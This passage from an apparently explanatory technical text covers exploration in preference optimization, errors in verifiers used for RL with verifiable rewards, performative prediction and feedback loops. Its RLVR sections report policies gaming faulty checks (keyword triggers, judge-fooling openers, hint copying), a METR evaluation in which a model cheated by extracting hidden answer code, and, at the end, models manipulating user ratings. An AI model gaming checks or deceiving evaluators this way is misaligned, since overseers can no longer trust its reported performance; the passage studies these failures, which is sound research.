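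The coefficient can be small for an easy problem even if the eluder dimension is large. Suppose a drug works at or above some unknown dose, and there are 1,000 possible doses. If a learner starts with the lowest dose and works upwards, its prediction can be wrong at any of them, so the eluder dimension is 1,000. But if the drug works at all, it works at the highest dose, so (ignoring side effects) a learner that always chooses that dose loses nothing, and the coefficient is 0. For a problem that really is hard, such as finding one good option hidden among $K$, the coefficient can be close to 1 unless $\gamma$ is comparable to $K$.

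*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* also reports that a different algorithm does better on a single ReLU unit than the unit's eluder dimension suggests. Dong and colleagues' lower bound rules out such an improvement for units with a freely adjustable constant. The result therefore presumably concerns a narrower class, such as units without the constant, which are positive for half of all directions.

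Worst-case results also don't show how an algorithm will do on ordinary problems. Foster and Rakhlin cite two studies in which an optimistic algorithm for general classes usually beat classification-based methods on a range of data sets, although it can fail badly when its assumptions don't hold. The evidence for optimism with neural networks is weaker. Dong and colleagues say optimism hadn't proved useful in deep reinforcement learning with learned models of the environment, partly because optimistic networks predict huge rewards that don't exist.

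### Exploring from a pretrained policy

Pretraining has already concentrated a language model's probability on sensible responses, so sampling from the model avoids nearly all of the $10^{470}$ strings. But Kim and colleagues showed that fresh labels on such samples are slow to help if the starting policy almost never writes the responses that matter.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that ordinary online DPO can fail for this reason even when there are only two possible responses. Each round adds one labeled pair from the current policy, and a policy's value is its reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a starting policy for which, with a probability that doesn't shrink as $\beta$ falls, every policy in the first

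$$\tfrac12\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds is at least 1/8 below the best achievable value. This is about 134,000 rounds for $\beta = 0.01$ and 36 billion for $\beta = 0.005$. The policy starts with such a low probability of writing the better response that no comparison includes it. As with the greedy learner and C, correct labels can't help if they never cover the underrated option.

Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, adds optimism to DPO. It compares one response from the current policy with one from the starting policy, and then chooses the new policy $\pi$ that minimizes

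$$\text{DPO loss} + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i),$$

where the $\tilde y_i$ are the responses that came from the starting policy and $\alpha$ sets the degree of optimism. The added term rewards the policy for making these ordinary responses less likely, which leaves more probability for others. The DPO loss keeps the policy consistent with the comparisons so far.

This is a form of optimism because the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

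$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = r(y) - V,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $V$ is the highest achievable value of reward minus penalty. For a response with a given reward, a lower probability implies a higher $V$. A policy that avoids ordinary responses is therefore acting as if there were better ones elsewhere, and the next comparisons test whether there are. The online version of Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization uses a similar idea. Its guarantee covers only linear rewards, however, and depends exponentially on the KL penalty.

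To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best value, XPO needs about $C_{\text{cov}} \ln|\Pi| / \varepsilon^2$ comparisons, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the range of rewards. $\Pi$ is the class of policies that the learner considers, and

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\ \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\, y}\ \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

measures how well a single distribution $\mu$ could cover all of them. In the two-response example, a $\mu$ that gives each response half the probability makes $C_{\text{cov}}$ at most 2. The guarantee doesn't require the starting policy to cover the good responses, although that policy supplies one response in each comparison.

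XPO can still run into the counting problem. If the class contains, for every possible response, a policy that always writes it, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is $10^{470}$. The method can be efficient only if the policies in the class overlap enough for one distribution to cover them, and the theorem doesn't establish whether this is true of a real language model. The theorem also assumes that the class contains the best policy and that the developer can solve the optimization problem in each round. Xie and colleagues expect that problem to become harder as $\beta$ falls.

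The experiments tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using three rounds with a large batch of comparisons in each. The baseline was the same procedure with $\alpha = 0$. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard measure win rates in chat, and GSM8K measures accuracy on school mathematics. Entries with three numbers give the percentage after each round.

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
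|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| DPO without optimism | 23.3, 23.7, 27.3 | 19.2, 20.1, 24.9 | 77.8, 72.1, 72.9 |
| XPO | 22.1, 24.7, 29.4 | 18.7, 23.2, 27.2 | 76.6, 75.5, 76.0 |

XPO was slightly behind after the first round and about two points ahead on both chat tests after the third. But Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift the win rates by three or four points, so the advantage could be due to chance. They also compared XPO with a model from an earlier project that used the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, and so needed four times as many responses. That model did better on AlpacaEval (31.7) and GSM8K (78.6) but worse on Arena-Hard (23.1). Drawing more samples and comparing the extremes therefore appears to be a strong alternative to deliberate optimism.

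Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, describe combining optimism for online data with pessimism for offline data as increasingly popular. Their method adds an error term for each label and a penalty that keeps most of these terms at zero. These terms can account for scattered mistakes by annotators, but not for a bias that affects every label.

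Such a bias is a particular concern in the XPO experiment because a fixed preference model supplied all the labels. If that model overrates an unusual kind of response, optimism makes the policy more likely to find such responses, and every new label repeats the error.

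## Whether automatic checks of answers are ground truth

For some tasks, developers can check answers with a program instead of a preference model. The program might compare the final number in a response with an answer key, or run the code in a response against unit tests, which check its output for chosen inputs. Researchers call anything that accepts or rejects responses in this way a verifier, and training on its results reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

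1. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. The verifier gives each response a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The training algorithm makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for this, the size of the adjustment depends on the response's advantage,

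$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If the verifier accepts two responses out of eight, each accepted response has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one has −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

Every sample helps correct the policy's errors about which responses the verifier accepts, just as real yeses and noes corrected the greedy learner's estimate of B. But because the verifier stays fixed, more samples can't correct any mismatch between its verdicts and what the designers want. RLVR is therefore bandit learning from ground truth only if the verifier is right. Otherwise the policy can exploit the verifier's mistakes as it would those of a frozen reward model.

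### Errors that average out

Let $f$ be the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts and $m$ the share of correct responses that it rejects. Let the true reward $r^*$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. If the verifier's errors depend only on whether the response is correct, its average reward is

$$\text{E}[r \mid r^*] = f + (1 - f - m)\, r^*.$$

With $f = 0.1$ and $m = 0.2$, a wrong response gets an average reward of 0.1 and a correct one gets 0.8. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes $f$, so the policy learns from the difference of 0.7, which would be 1 with a perfect verifier.

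Suppose the yeses in the three-option example are correct responses. This verifier would change the rates of A, B and C from 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.52, 0.45 and 0.66. The order stays the same, but the gaps shrink to 70%, so telling two options apart takes about twice as many trials. If $f + m$ were 1, the verifier would accept correct and wrong responses equally often and the policy would learn nothing. If $f + m$ were above 1, training would favor wrong responses.

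False acceptances are a particular problem when correct responses are rare. If only 1% of the policy's responses are correct, the same verifier correctly accepts 0.8% of all responses and wrongly accepts 9.9%, so only about one in thirteen accepted responses is correct.

Gupta and Joshi describe experiments that mostly fit this model. In a study by Lv and others, the language model Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the math test MATH-500 when the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and 75.9% when they reversed none. It didn't learn with 50% reversed, where the formula leaves no difference to learn from. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, which the formula doesn't predict.

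Slower learning can also lead to a worse result, because training may stop before the policy catches up and because a KL penalty has more influence when the reward signal is weaker. A study by El Mansouri and others used a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, and found that random errors lowered results by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Other training settings may have caused some of this loss.

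### Errors the policy can trigger

If the verifier wrongly accepts any response that contains a certain word, the policy can learn to write that word, but it can't learn to cause random errors.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with an exact verifier, added faults to it, and trained the model Qwen3-1.7B-Base against each faulty version. The model's accuracy was 20.6% before training.

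| Fault in the verifier | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

The two keywords had different effects because of what the model wrote alongside them. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start of a response and followed it with mostly correct arithmetic. Once nearly every response contained the word, the verifier accepted them all, the advantages fell to zero and learning stopped. With "python", the model wrote Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number as its supposed output. Training reinforced this behavior instead of correct arithmetic, and accuracy collapsed.

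Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that an exact verifier would give to responses containing the trigger. The conditional advantage is positive if those responses are better than the rest of their group. In another experiment, they rewarded various three-word phrases.

| Rewarded phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
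|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage. The first was common enough for training to reinforce it, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer and disappeared because responses without it were correct more often.

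A verifier's initial error rate doesn't predict the damage. In one test, Egashira and colleagues took a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer and made it stricter, so that it accepted them on only one side. The results got worse, apparently because the policy learned to aim too high or too low. But the policy didn't exploit a verifier that accepted "python" responses only half the time.

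False rejections did much less harm, since the policy could learn to avoid them. When a verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese. A second model, OLMo3-7B, got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than with an exact verifier.

Egashira and colleagues also used the exact verifier in some of the training steps. Using it in one step in ten largely prevented accuracy from leveling off early, but preventing a collapse required using it in every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept triggering the fault while also giving correct answers.

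### How often real verifiers are wrong

Gupta and Joshi find that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it.

Answer checkers with fixed rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In a study by Cai and others, one such checker accepted no wrong answers on MATH-500 but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. Differences in notation, such as "1/2" instead of "0.5", are a common cause. In an audit by Xin, four configurations of widely used math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the right one. Xin also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more.

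Unit tests tend to accept some wrong programs because they try only some inputs. The tests in MBPP, a set of programming problems, accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of such programs turned out to be wrong. Rajan searched for faults in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and found that 28.5% of the sampled tasks had tests that accepted a repair known to be incorrect.

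A proof checker such as Lean guarantees that an accepted proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement correctly translates the original problem. An audit of five benchmarks reported 4,833 faults, including formal statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove. One system translated answers into formal statements and then proved them, but only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

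Language models that judge answers usually accept too many wrong ones. Cai and others found that one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The noise model gives this judge a difference of 0.50, so a policy should still learn from it if the errors are random. But policies can trigger some judges' errors. Zhao and others found that Llama-3-70B accepted responses consisting of only a single symbol or a generic opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time. When they trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its responses became "Thought Process:".

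Almost all these error rates come from fixed collections of responses, so they may be too low for a policy that has learned to exploit the verifier. But policies don't always learn to exploit a verifier's faults. When Zhang trained a policy on the incomplete MBPP tests for 800 steps, wrongly accepted programs didn't become more common. The faulty tests raised the training reward without affecting accuracy on other problems.

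### Mistakes that many prompts accept

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer a possible explanation for why some faults spread and others don't. They trained a very small language model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem, so the false-acceptance rate was constant, but they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

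Before training, about 13% of the answers the automatic check accepted were wrong. When the check accepted each wrong answer for only one problem, training reduced this to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, 16% of accepted answers were wrong after training, and true accuracy was 84.0%.

The difference arises because the same parameters produce the answers to every problem. Suppose the verifier accepts "13" for only one problem. Whenever the model writes "13" for any of the other 63, the verifier rejects it, and the update makes "13" less likely for all the problems. If the verifier accepts "13" for every problem, all the updates make it more likely. In a simplified version of the theory, updates from the other problems make a wrong answer more likely if the share of problems for which the verifier accepts it is higher than the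 policy's overall pass rate, and less likely if the share is lower. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the effect disappeared.

Exploitation was also much worse at higher learning rates. Ten runs with the fully shared wrong answer ended with between 2% and 56% of accepted answers wrong. At the two highest rates, even wrong answers accepted on only one problem became more common. The more reliable result is that sharing made exploitation worse at every learning rate where training was stable.

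This would fit the results of the larger experiments. Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted "python" on every problem, while incomplete unit tests probably accept different wrong programs for different problems. Li and colleagues propose their explanation only as a hypothesis, but if it is right, developers should first repair the faults that many prompts share. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart.

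### Checks that cover only part of the goal

A verifier can check one property perfectly and still miss most of what the designers want. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using access rules that allow or block an AI agent's requests based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain each decision by naming the responsible features. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered. They trained the model against an exact score based on this calculation and against several partial checks.

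| What the training reward checked | Score on that check after training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Whether the named features were enough to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Whether the explanation included the features that mattered | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Whether the decision was right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The true score was 0.731 before training. Neither of the two checks on the named features penalized irrelevant ones, so the policy learned to name more features. In one case it named eight when only three settled the decision. The check on the decision itself gave the policy nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps, because nearly every response already had the right decision.

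Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each check scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half. The rate was 21% for the check on whether the features were enough, 13% for the check on whether they were included, and 50% for the decision check. A verifier that didn't distinguish three closely related features scored the worse explanation higher only 3% of the time, and training against it did no harm. This measure can be more informative than a count of errors because it also reflects which responses benefit from a fault. But it requires true scores for the test explanations, and the size of the damage varied between training setups. In all ten repeat runs, the check on whether the features were enough led to a lower true score than the exact reward did.

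For open-ended questions, the verifier is often a language model that applies a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with such a verifier on medical and science questions, and compared the verifier's judgements with those of three stronger models. On medical questions, a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, disagreed with the majority of the three on 17% of criteria, and it more often accepted what the majority rejected than the reverse.

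A three-member panel reviewed the criteria for which the policy newly received credit during training. The panel unanimously rejected the credit for 39% of these criteria at the first measurement and 65% by the end. In a typical error, the verifier credited a response that met only half of a two-part criterion. With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

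The stronger verifier couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Gupta and Joshi report that judges using the rubrics preferred the trained policy's answers, but judges without them preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

### What the training record can't reveal

A rising reward doesn't show whether the policy is improving. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct response, the policy's true accuracy is $p(1-q)$. If training raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 while $q$ rises from 0.3 to 0.7, true accuracy falls from 35% to 24%.

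Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze a smooth version of training with a fixed verifier. For correct responses ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected responses ($N$), let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log of each group's total probability. Each gradient is the direction in which a change in the policy's parameters most increases that log probability. As long as all three groups occur, $q$ grows exactly when

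$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative, and for given gradients it grows with $q$, so exploitation can reinforce itself. In one simulation, accuracy improved when 10% of accepted responses were initially wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell from the start when 50% were.

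Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone isn't enough to detect wrong responses that the verifier accepted. Suppose every accepted response is correct in one world and half are wrong in another. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, the rewards, updates and resulting policies are also the same, so no analysis of the record can tell the two worlds apart. A bandit learner can't calculate its true regret from its own scores for the same reason. The proof assumes that nobody has other information about correctness. In practice, a person who reads a few responses may recognize the errors immediately.

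Such audits, which supply new ground truth, worked well in an experiment with Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, and the researchers had already trained the model on some responses that copied the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

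Moya and colleagues then added a correction that made accepted errors found in audits less likely, and adjusted it to avoid slowing the growth in acceptance. With audits of every accepted response, 97.2% of responses were correct, compared with 95.2% with audits of a random quarter. Their theorem requires the audits to cover all the errors the policy makes, so it does not guarantee the second result.

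Automatic checks cause similar problems when researchers use them to evaluate a model. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

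| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the highest is well beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably, since those tasks take people at most about a day. The lowest counts a cheating attempt as a failure even if the model could have completed the task honestly, and it still counts any cheating that METR missed as success. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The evaluation doesn't show whether training rewarded the model for cheating.

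### Narrow tasks and repaired verifiers

Automatic checks can still be very good rewards. In the arithmetic experiment, the designers wanted only the right number, and training with the exact verifier raised accuracy from 20.6% to 85.6%. Policies trained this way also can't raise their reward through flattery or longer answers, unless these change the number being checked.

Developers can extend such checks to more complicated tasks by dividing the tasks into parts. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use simulated phone apps to send messages or schedule events. Its verifier compares every action that changes something in the apps with a list of required actions. It requires an exact match for details such as identification numbers, and uses a language model only for text whose wording can vary. It also checks the order and timing of actions. On 450 runs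 that people had labeled, 99% of the runs it accepted were successful, and it accepted 95% of all successful runs. For a language model judging alone, the figures were 53% and 83%. These results don't show how accurate the verifier would be if a policy were trained to satisfy it.

Developers can also repair a verifier when they find an exploit and then train again, which adds ground truth in the same way as a new round of labels. Gupta and Joshi describe several successful repairs. In one set of agent tasks, stronger protection for the graders reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. Li, Wu and Liu searched for short strings that made a language-model judge accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. This prevented all eight of the collapses that false acceptances had caused, but a new search found strings that still made the judge accept wrong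 answers 8.75% to 31% of the time.

Repairs to automatic checks can introduce new errors. When Rajan had a language model write new tests for faulty programming tasks, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defenses against exploitable false acceptances during training, each on a single task or a few models.

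## Models that change the data they are retrained on

UCB1's guarantee assumes that an option's true rate stays the same however often the learner picks it. This assumption is false for many deployed models. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. The bank's data then seem to confirm the prediction, although the applicant might have repaid a cheaper loan.

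Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative if they influence the outcomes they are about. In their framework, the data come from a distribution $D(\theta)$ that depends on the parameters $\theta$ of the deployed model. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it causes:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \text{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right].$$

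A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that deploying this model produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own deployment would produce. Retraining minimizes loss on the data already collected, so if it converges, it converges to a stable model, which need not be optimal.

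### A perfect fit that isn't the best choice

Suppose a shop gives a product $\theta$ units of shelf space. Each unit brings in $z$, and the space costs $\theta^2/2$, so the shop's loss (the negative of its profit) is $\theta^2/2 - z\theta$. Customers buy more of what they see often, so the mean of $z$ is $1 + 0.25\theta$. The shop doesn't know this. It chooses the $\theta$ that minimizes its loss on its latest sales, which is the average of $z$ in those sales.

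| Shelf space $\theta$ | Mean of $z$ that results | Best $\theta$ for those data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −0.750 |
| 1.25 | 1.3125 | 1.3125 | −0.859 |
| 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | −0.889 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

Starting from 0, retraining gives 1, 1.25 and 1.3125, and converges to 4/3. At that point the shop predicts average sales exactly, and any other amount of space would have a higher loss on the data it then has. But two units of space would give a loss of −1, the lowest possible.

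If the shop started at 2, retraining would move it away. Based on the data collected at 2, the best choice would appear to be 1.5, with a predicted loss of −1.125. Once customers saw the product less often, the actual loss would be −0.9375, and further retraining would bring the shop back to 4/3.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never give a reason to change them. They also distinguish two ways to reduce performative risk, learning (fitting the current data better) and steering (changing the data). Moving from 4/3 to 2 raises the loss on the current data by 0.222, but the resulting change in customers' behavior lowers the loss by 0.333. Retraining accounts for only the first effect.

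### When retraining converges

Whether retraining converges depends on three quantities. The first, $\varepsilon$, limits how far the data distribution moves when $\theta$ changes by one unit. The second, $\beta$, limits how much a change in the data or in $\theta$ can alter the slope of the loss. The third, $\gamma$, is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of $\theta$, and more curvature holds the best model more firmly in place. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Retraining therefore converges to a single stable model if

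$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

In the shop example, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, so the distance from 4/3 shrinks to a quarter of its previous value each round.

If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a traffic app predicts the chance of a jam on a certain road. If the prediction is at least one half, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. If it is lower, they all take the road and it jams. An app that retrains on the latest day's data will alternate between predicting 0 and 1 forever, because no prediction is stable. Perdomo and colleagues use the same pattern as a counterexample.

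Retraining on all the data so far works better. The predictions would then be 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43, and would approach one half. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a similar result for any learning algorithm whose regret, measured on the data that actually arrived, grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$. If the developer deploys a model drawn at random from the sequence the algorithm produced, no fixed model would have done better on the resulting data by more than $\text{Regret}(T)/T$ on average. This holds however people respond to the predictions, even if their response jumps at a threshold. Finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable, even when one exists.

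However, the result guarantees only stability. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model and an optimal one can differ by at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L_z$ limits how strongly the loss responds to the data. If the shop has two units of space, this bound is 1 and the true distance is 0.67. Now suppose the shop has ten units, and each one raises the mean of $z$ by 0.75. Retraining still converges, to 4 units and a loss of −8, but filling all ten would give a loss of −35. The bound is 15, more than the full range of ten units.

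Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, therefore minimize performative risk directly. They identify conditions under which it is convex, so a learner can reach the optimum by repeatedly taking small steps that reduce it. The ten-unit shop doesn't meet these conditions because its performative risk is concave.

Real data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) combines both kinds of change in one framework and analyzes when repeated retraining can keep up with them.

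### Deployments as bandit trials

The shop can discover the advantage of two units only by learning how customers respond to a change. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) treats every possible model as an option and every deployment as a trial. It defines regret as the sum, over all deployments, of the difference between the deployed model's performative risk and the lowest possible one. A shop that stays at 4/3 adds 0.111 to its regret with every deployment, even though it sees no error in its data.

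A standard bandit algorithm could solve this problem, but it would use only the average loss of each deployed model. The learner actually sees a sample of the data that the model caused. Since it knows the loss function, it can also calculate how any other model would have done on those data. The only thing it can't calculate is how the data would change if it deployed the other model, and $\varepsilon$ limits that change. With the data from $\theta$, it can bound the performative risk of $\theta'$:

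$$\text{PR}(\theta') \ge \text{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta')\right] - L_z\,\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta' - \theta\rVert.$$

Suppose the shop has four units of space, has deployed 4/3 of a unit, and knows that $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.25. On its current data, using all four units would give a loss of 2.67. The extra space could raise the mean of $z$ by at most 0.67, which would reduce the loss by at most 2.67. The loss therefore can't fall below 0, so the shop can reject four units without trying them. Using two units would give a loss of −0.67 on the current data, and the loss could be as low as −1, so two units are worth testing.

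This single deployment rules out every value of $\theta$ below about 0.89 or above about 2.67. If the shop had seen only its own loss of −0.889 and known only that the loss changes smoothly with $\theta$, it couldn't have ruled out any values.

Jagadeesan and colleagues use such bounds to decide which models to deploy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their regret after $T$ deployments is at most

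$$\sqrt{T} + T^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}}\,(L_z\varepsilon)^{\frac{d}{d+2}}.$$

Here $d$ is at most the number of parameters, and can be much smaller if few models are close to optimal. If the model does not influence the data, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and only the first term remains, so halving the average regret takes four times as many deployments. If the second term dominates and $d$ is 10, halving it takes 4,096 times as many. Seeing the whole distribution therefore helps most when the model's influence is weak.

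The guarantee also assumes that deploying the same model twice has the same effect both times. This is false if people remember earlier deployments.

### Regret that includes the learner's influence

When people do remember, ordinary regret can hide the damage. It compares the learner's choice in each round with a different choice in that round, but keeps the history the same. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose policy regret instead, which compares the learner with one that had made the other choice from the beginning. If $f_t$ is the loss in round $t$, which may depend on all the choices so far, the two measures are

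$$\text{ordinary regret} = \max_y\ \text{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t) - f_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},y)\right],$$

$$\text{policy regret} = \text{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t) - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

Suppose the shop's customers respond to the shelf space they saw last week. After a thousand weeks at 4/3 units, the shop's ordinary regret is 0, because that amount is the best choice every week for customers used to it. Its policy regret is about 111, because customers used to two units would have bought more.

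A learner can achieve low ordinary regret by making every option bad. If an advert offends a visitor so much that they never buy anything again, no other advert could do better in later rounds, so those rounds add nothing to ordinary regret.

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low in every world where early choices can affect rewards indefinitely. Whichever first choice the learner is likely to make might be the one that lowers its rewards in all the remaining rounds. Ortner's learner had the same problem when its first action moved it permanently to another state.

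If each loss depends only on the current choice and the previous $m$ choices, the learner can repeat each choice for more than $m$ rounds and update on the average loss. The first $m$ losses still reflect the previous choice, but the rest show the full effect of the new one. Updating less often helps because a learner that switches too quickly never sees that full effect. For a bandit problem with a fixed number of options, this method gives a worst-case policy regret over $T$ rounds proportional to $T^{2/3}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million rounds, the learner would hold each choice for about 100 rounds and have a policy regret of about 10,000, compared with an ordinary regret of about 1,000 against an opponent that doesn't react.

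### Records that follow the patrols

The data can depend on the model even if the world stays the same. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a case in which a police officer visits one of two areas each day. The chance of visiting an area is proportional to the number of incidents recorded there so far, and only the officer's visits produce new records. Each area's crime rate is fixed, and the officer finds crime at that rate when visiting.

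Suppose a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in the first area and an 11% chance in the second. If patrols were proportional to crime, the second area would get about 52% of them, but in the model its share approaches 100%. This happens because every recorded incident makes another visit more likely, and every visit can produce another record.

If the two rates are equal, chance determines the long-run split of patrols between the areas. When each area starts with one recorded incident, every split is equally likely, so half the time one area ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols.

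The loop arises because the system counts incidents without dividing by the number of visits. The greedy learner in the three-option example kept averages, so its estimate for an option didn't rise just because it chose that option often.

Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations based on estimates of drug crime in Oakland. The busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with all of them. Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop, since they don't depend on patrols. With equal weight on reports and on incidents found by police, the busier area gets about 60% of the patrols under the model's formula, which is still too high.

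The proposed correction discards records from each area in proportion to how often police patrol it. If police visit an area on 90% of days, the system ignores 90% of the incidents they find there. This serves the same purpose as dividing by the old policy's probabilities when learning from logs. In simulations, the correction brought the shares close to the true ones, even with a version of the commercial program PredPol, though that program's predictions remained noisy. But Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction might not work unless police and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere.

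### When a policy changes its judges

A language model trained on users' ratings can influence its own training data by influencing the users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users. In each iteration, the current policy talked to the users, they gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the policy trained on these ratings. In iterated RLHF, collecting new ratings of the policy's latest responses helped to correct overrated responses. Here the policy also got such ratings, but they could be wrong, and the policy could influence them.

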